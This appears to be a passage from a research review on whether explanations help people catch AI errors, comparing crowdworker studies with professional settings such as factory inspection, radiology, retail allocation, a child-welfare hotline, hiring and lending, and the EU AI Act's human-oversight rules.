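Explanations helped professionals in two experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the other, conducted online, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

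Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a possible problem. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to also see a heatmap highlighting the part of the image responsible for a low score. The score was the same with and without the heatmap, so this design isolates the effect of the explanation.

Senoner and colleagues mainly measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of problem images that people caught and the share of normal images that they passed. It gives both kinds of image equal weight, however rare the problems are.

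| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions accepted (overreliance) | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

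In the factory, heatmaps improved workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3 to 12). Workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, without taking longer. They compared each board with a picture of one without faults, so a heatmap that marked a missing component showed them exactly where to look.

Most of the gain came from workers accepting more of the AI's correct predictions. Workers without heatmaps wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 boards each, compared with about three for workers with heatmaps. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so the drop in overreliance from 13.6% to 3.1% amounts to about half a board per person.

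For the radiologists, heatmaps instead reduced false alarms, from about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays to about 10, while the share of lesions they caught stayed the same. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit in both settings to people following the AI when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong, but the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of its wrong predictions than those without. The AI was again wrong on only five images, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, the radiologists' results look more like a general shift towards agreeing with the AI than a better ability to spot its mistakes.

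That shift was useful because this AI was good at recognising healthy lungs, raising a false alarm on only three of the 43 healthy X-rays. But it missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, while radiologists missed less than one on average. A heatmap that persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more on X-rays with lesions would have been harmful, but seven X-rays are too few to tell whether this happened.

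The factory workers received their normal salary and the radiologists a fixed payment, so neither group earned more for better answers. The radiologists spent about 10 of the 42 seconds allowed on each X-ray. They may have worked quickly because nothing depended on their answers. Radiologists examining their own patients might have found the lesions, or ruled them out, without needing a heatmap.

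Here too, the share of defects and lesions was artificial, at 14%, and higher than these professionals would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because people with and without heatmaps saw the same images. That makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the size of the benefit may differ in practice. In the X-ray experiment, about 39% of the images that radiologists flagged with heatmaps showed a lesion, against 31% without. If the error rates stayed the same and only 1% of patients had lesions, those figures would be about 4% and 3%. The heatmaps would still prevent many false alarms, but most alarms would be false with or without them. People may also look less carefully when they rarely find anything.

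### When the decisions reached the shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment that came closer to live work. It took place at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The outcomes included sales, revenue and how often shops ran out of stock, so a poor decision could cost the company money. Brown describes the experiment for MIT's business school in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

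Employees made half of the decisions with a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. They made the other half with a machine-learning system that used sixteen weeks of sales, promotions and holidays, and whose reasoning was much harder to follow. They accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning system. Where the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

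DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees to find out why. When the simple algorithm recommended a surprising number, the employees could see how it was calculated, and they made up stories about what the algorithm had left out. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, people who could see inside the model corrected its worst mistakes less often. Transparency can evidently make people either more or less likely to follow a model's answer.

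The Tapestry experiment doesn't isolate the effect of transparency, because the two algorithms used different data and gave different recommendations. Employees also knew that respected coworkers had helped to develop and test the machine-learning system, and DeStefano and colleagues think this was partly why employees accepted its advice. A fairer test would use one algorithm and show its reasoning for only some of the decisions. The transparency in this experiment was also limited to a rule simple enough for employees to work through, with no explanation of each recommendation.

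Medical research often has a similar problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with an AI and its explanations than without either. The comparison doesn't show how much of that improvement, if any, came from the explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people working with and without AI reported positive outcomes. Such comparisons show whether the whole system helps. The review found both positive and negative effects from explanations and from showing how uncertain the AI was.

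### Why explanations helped some professionals

The fraud analysts, factory workers and radiologists were all experienced people judging real cases, but explanations helped only some of these groups, so using professionals and realistic tasks doesn't guarantee either result. Real consequences don't reliably predict the result either. Heatmaps helped people who had no money or patients at stake, while Tapestry employees did worse with the more transparent algorithm when their decisions counted. None of these researchers varied the stakes, so a larger reward or a live case might still change how much an explanation helps.

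The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference either. If the redesigned fraud experiment is evaluated by balanced accuracy, as the heatmap experiments were, the analysts get about 69% with the score alone and 64% or 65% with real explanations. Those differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that explanations had a benefit the original measure missed.

The results are more consistent with differences in how easily people could check the AI's answer. A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot, compare it with the picture of a good board and see whether a part is missing. This resembles the highlighted route in the maze experiments. A fraud analyst may read that the score rose because the card is new or the delivery address is far away, but those facts were already on the screen and can't prove that the buyer stole the card. A senior analyst may have to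 contact the customer to find out. X-rays fall in between, because a radiologist can look at the highlighted area and still be unsure whether it shows a lesion.

The quality of the AI's advice probably matters too. The factory's AI was right on 97.5% of boards, and workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often. The merchant's AI had already handled the purchases it was confident about, leaving the analysts the rest. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that it also relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case an explanation would mostly show them what they had already noticed.

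These differences occurred together with differences in the people, the images and the kind of explanation, so the comparison can only suggest causes. One possible cause is how easily people can check an explanation, and a proposal from the fraud analysts would test it. They wanted explanations that they could easily verify against other parts of the data, on a single screen, with a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. Researchers could show some purchases with the usual list of features and others with the same list next to the customer's earlier orders and addresses. If only the second version helped, that would greatly strengthen the case for ease of checking as a cause.

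## What crowdworker results can say about professional oversight

Many crowdworkers, like salaried professionals, earn the same whether they get a case right or wrong. But professionals also have liability, reputation and conscience to make them careful, and most user studies leave these out.

Professionals don't necessarily check an AI more carefully than crowdworkers do, so low-stakes studies may not exaggerate overreliance. The stakes are higher on the job, but other conditions differ too, and some of them encourage less checking. The table gives the direction that cost-benefit reasoning would predict for each difference.

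| What changes on the job | Likely effect on overreliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More expertise | Lower | An expert can spot some wrong answers without help |
| Harm falls on someone else | Unclear | Conscience adds to the stake, but the decision-maker may feel only part of the harm |
| Accountability | Depends on what people answer for | Blame for errors encourages checking, while blame for overruling the AI discourages it |
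| Heavier workload | Higher | Each check takes time from other cases |
| Rarer AI errors | Higher | Most checks find nothing |
| Repeated use | Unclear | People can learn where the AI fails, or get used to accepting its answers |

Expertise should help more with diagnosis than with forecasting. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that research on people following machines too readily (overreliance) has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a person can in principle find out the truth. Research on people ignoring good advice (underreliance) has mostly used forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested. A radiologist can learn to recognise a tumour, but even an experienced loan officer cannot see whether a borrower will repay. On forecasts, an expert's confidence may increase underreliance more than it reduces overreliance.

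### What people have to answer for

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available information shows it is wrong. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

Professional pilots responded less clearly to being made accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

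Pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, a crowdwork study that introduces accountability may exaggerate what a new reporting rule would achieve in a profession that already has many such rules. The evidence is weak, though, because the link between felt accountability and checking comes from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

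Accountability can also make people more willing to accept an AI's answer. Suppose a professional expects twice as much blame for a mistake she makes by overruling the AI as for one she makes by following it. To minimize her expected blame, she should overrule the AI only when she is more than two-thirds sure that it is wrong. If she is 60% sure, she will accept an answer she thinks is probably wrong. A crowdworker has no such reason to defer, because her pay doesn't depend on whose mistake it was.

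### When the AI is rarely wrong

Researchers usually make the AI in a study wrong quite often, because otherwise they would collect too few errors to analyse. Participants in the easier maze experiment saw six wrong suggestions in about twenty minutes. If the AI had been wrong 1% of the time, they would have needed about 600 mazes, or six to seven hours, to see that many. In a session of thirty mazes, about three-quarters of participants wouldn't have seen any errors.

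The error rate also changes how much a check is worth. If checking always reveals whether the AI is wrong, a check is worth, on average, the error rate multiplied by the stake. In a hypothetical study where the AI is wrong in 30% of cases and the stake is 50 cents, that is 15 cents. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of real cases, a check with the same stake is worth half a cent. The stake would have to be $15, thirty times as large, to give the same incentive to check.

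Many professional decisions have stakes far more than thirty times as large, but checking them usually takes longer too. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to check a scan and her time is worth $120 an hour, so each check costs $10. At an error rate of 1%, checking is worthwhile only if the stake is above $1,000. If a missed tumour does $500,000 worth of harm and she gives that harm its full weight, a check is worth $5,000 and she will check every scan. But if she weighs only what she would bear herself, through liability, reputation and conscience, and that amounts to $500, a check is worth $5 and she will accept every answer. High stakes for the patient therefore don't guarantee more checking.

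Rare errors also make overreliance rates harder to compare. If a study participant accepts 20% of the AI's wrong answers and the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, the participant accepts six errors per hundred cases. A doctor who accepts every answer from an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases has an overreliance rate of 100% but accepts only one error per hundred cases. A hospital would need to know both the overreliance rate and the number of accepted errors per hundred cases, and a user study with an artificial error rate provides neither.

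An explanation could be most useful here by showing people which cases to check. If a display singled out 5% of the scans and all the errors were among them, one in five of those scans would be wrong. Checking one of them would be twenty times as likely to find an error as checking a scan at random. A stake only one and a half times the study's would then give people as much reason to check as participants had. Studies with frequent errors are poor tests of this benefit, because nearly every case is already worth checking.

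Skitka reports in *Automation* an experiment with an aid that was right more often than the aids in most explanation studies. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task for course credit, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

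Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for students without the aid.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overestimating it doesn't explain these errors. They were probably saving attention for the joystick, which fits the cost-benefit account. But the experiment tested only one error rate, so it can't show whether they would have been even less careful if the aid had failed less often.

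### Long sessions and long experience

Professionals may review cases for hours, while a crowdwork session is often over in twenty minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance. People speed up even without a deadline. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six radiology experiments in which participants assessed 27 to 100 cases per session. The time per case fell by 9% to 23% during a session. In the longer sessions, participants also became more inclined to call an image normal, so they caught fewer lesions or raised fewer false alarms. The shorter mammogram sessions didn't show this shift.

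The reanalysis didn't study AI advice, but a reader who becomes quicker to call images normal might also become quicker to accept an AI's "normal". It is uncertain whether this happens in hospitals. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* quotes the researchers' warning that the effects won't carry over if readers were only adapting to the test.

Over months of use, a professional can learn things about an AI that a crowdworker cannot. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. But people first have to find out about the mistake. A recruiter seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so years of using the AI may teach her little about its errors in those cases.

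Long use of an AI could also weaken the skills professionals need to check its output. Someone who learned to read scans with the AI may lack the independent judgment of someone who learned before it arrived. A one-hour study with today's experts can't show how the next generation will perform.

### The same mammograms at work and in a test

Two studies of mammogram screening compared how the same specialists judged the same images at work and in a test. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had judged in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had seen. They performed significantly better in the clinic (*p* = .035), and their performance there varied less between radiologists (*p* < .01).

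Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found nearly the opposite when ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 of their own past cases. Median performance was higher in the test than in the clinic. Three readers did significantly better in at least one test condition, and none did significantly worse.

Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the clinic because readers there sometimes had extra images or computer assistance that the test left out. Their own results suggest that such information matters. When readers could see a woman's previous mammograms, their test readings agreed with their clinical reports almost as well as two test readings agreed with each other. Agreement was lower without those mammograms.

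Soh and colleagues' choice of cases may also explain part of the improvement in the test. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although a few sets had fewer misses. This fixed the reader's clinical record on those cancers at about 50% caught. A reader who normally catches 80% of cancers would be likely to beat 50% on a second reading, even if the setting made no difference.

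The two studies don't establish whether people are more careful at work. Participants had no AI advice to accept or reject, and the test sets contained far more cancer than a normal day's work. Screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women, while Soh and colleagues aimed for 20 cancers in each set of 200, roughly fourteen times the usual rate. Still, variation was lower in the clinic, so a small laboratory study may make experts seem less consistent than they are at work.

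### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues had a rare chance to see what professionals do with wrong advice when the consequences are serious. Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

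Because of a fault, some of the tool's database queries returned zero instead of a family's history, so the score on the screen was sometimes wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the score it should have shown and compared the workers' decisions with both scores. They analysed 11,802 cases in which workers had a real choice.

| Cases | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct label "mandatory", before the tool | 58% |
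| Correct label "mandatory", after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed a score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed a score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |

After the tool arrived, the workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely, but not blindly. They were about twice as likely to investigate a case that showed a middling score if its true score was higher. When they investigated these underrated cases, social workers opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases with similar displayed scores.

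They were worse at noticing when a score was too high. Except among the highest scores, they treated overrated cases much like correctly rated ones. They also investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. These investigations weren't necessarily mistakes, since the caller might have said something worrying that the tool didn't take into account.

Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these cases, it is hard to see why investigations of them rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. Perhaps workers learned from the tool which parts of a family's record to look at. Because this is a comparison over time, other changes at the hotline could also explain the rise, although De-Arteaga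 and colleagues found no change in policy or in the kinds of calls.

High stakes alone don't explain why the workers did so well. They could look up the correct family history in another system, had time to do so and had made these decisions before the tool existed. Checking was therefore fairly easy, as it was in the mazes where explanations reduced overreliance. The fault was also visible, since workers could see that the tool had missed a record, but they might not notice a bad prediction based on all the right records.

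The tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have led them to trust the list and stop looking at the original records. Nobody has tested which would have happened. A crowdwork study could test this by showing participants invented families, giving one group a score and another a score with a faulty list.

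### Professionals hiring and lending for small bonuses

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals under conditions much like those of a crowdwork study. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany through online panels to find out whether human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

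The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

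About a third of the professionals decided without an AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. Each AI graded the applicants and showed how each characteristic contributed to the grade. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, while lenders earned what the borrower repaid. On average, recruiters received €6.00 and lenders €4.40. Only one of the twelve choices counted towards pay. If each was equally likely to count, choosing someone who solved ten more sums would have raised a recruiter's expected pay by about 14 cents. The choices also affected applicants, who earned a wage of about €4.30 if hired.

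The professionals followed both AIs about equally, and not very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, so if the goal was to earn money, they relied on it too little.

The AIs still influenced whom the professionals chose. Working alone, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

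*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight* concludes that oversight may not prevent discrimination. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), suggests that oversight may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people who can overrule a biased AI don't necessarily remove its bias. But it had no group in which the AI made every decision alone. Since the professionals followed the AI's grades so loosely, they probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have on its own.

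It is also debatable whether the participants were overseers. Nobody gave them the job of preventing discrimination, and their bonus rewarded picking the best performers. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. A company that wanted recruiters to catch biased recommendations would have to tell them to do so and evaluate them on it.

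The experiment shows that recruiting professionals doesn't by itself make a study realistic. The participants were experienced, but they were paid a few euros to predict how many sums a stranger could do, and they had no manager or future colleague to worry about.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

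- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule its output
- intervene or stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

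A low-stakes study can provide evidence about some of these abilities. For example, a company could test whether overseers can interpret a heatmap by giving trained radiologists plenty of time and a good bonus for correct answers. If they still couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, it would be hard to argue that the heatmap enables them to oversee the AI. If they could, the study would show that they are able to catch errors, but not that they would do so during a busy workday.

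The same test with crowdworkers would provide much weaker evidence. They lack the competence and training that the Act calls for, so their failure wouldn't show that a system breaks the rules, nor would their success show that it complies, particularly if the study used frequent errors that were easy to spot. And no user study can show that an employee has the authority to overrule the AI, because that depends on how the employer treats people who overrule it.

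Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could therefore argue that its staff are able to overrule the AI even if they almost never do. How strict to be about this depends partly on what oversight is for. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies several purposes in the literature, including reducing bias and error, and making a person accountable. A reviewer who accepts everything might provide accountability on paper, since each decision can be attributed to her, but she does nothing to reduce bias or error.

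### Which conclusions carry over

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that results from simplified studies don't generalise to real use. They ask for application-grounded evaluation, with a sample and comparison good enough to isolate what the explanation adds. Very few experiments meet all these requirements, and even those are mainly evidence about a particular workplace.

Simplified studies are useful because researchers can change one thing at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers caught many wrong scores, but could not tell whether this was due to the workers' experience, their access to the records or something else. They call for controlled experiments to find out. Large numbers of crowdworkers can take part in such experiments, and a wrong score doesn't put a child at risk.

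A researcher who asks whether a crowdwork result carries over to professional oversight may want to know whether the same mechanism operates there, whether an explanation helps or harms there, or how large its effect will be. Crowdwork results are much better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

A mechanism is the reason a change in the study affects what people do. For example, people may check more because checking takes less effort. To show that this mechanism is general, researchers need to vary the effort directly and get the same result across different tasks and kinds of people. They also need evidence that it can operate in the workplace. If doctors never open the explanations, for instance, the explanations can't make checking easier for them. Usage logs and timing data could show whether doctors use the explanations, without an experiment.

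Even a mechanism that carries over perfectly from crowdworkers to professionals may have no visible effect. The doctor in the earlier example accepts every answer because a check is worth $5 to her and costs $10. An explanation that cuts the check from five minutes to three lowers the cost to $6, and she still won't check. If it cuts the check to one minute, the cost falls to $2 and she will check every scan.

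The direction can also reverse. Suppose another doctor feels $2,000 of the harm, so a check is worth $20 to her and she always checks. An explanation reduces the cost of a check from $10 to $8, but it looks so convincing that she thinks the AI is wrong in only 0.3% of cases. A check then seems to be worth only $6, so she stops checking, and overreliance gets worse even though checking has become easier. To predict the direction, researchers therefore need an experiment with the intended users, at something like their normal workload and with errors nearly as rare as in practice. If that isn't possible, they could at least vary the error rate and the stakes with crowdworkers and see whether the direction stays the same.

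Estimating the size of the effect requires data from the workplace itself, because the size depends on all the differences in the table at once. It also requires a very large number of cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know, to within 10 percentage points, how much an explanation changes the share of the AI's wrong answers that its radiologists accept. If that share is around half, the hospital needs about 190 wrong answers with the explanation and another 190 without it. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, collecting that many takes about 38,000 scans, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for all of them.

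The hospital could learn sooner how radiologists handle wrong answers by planting some, but a radiologist who accepted one might send a sick patient home. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise say that a randomised trial with wrong scores would have been unethical at the hotline. They could study such errors only because the tool had broken by accident and the county was open about it. Planted errors might be acceptable if a second reader reviewed each affected scan before anyone acted on the result. But the radiologists would probably have to know that some answers were false, and that alone could make them check more.
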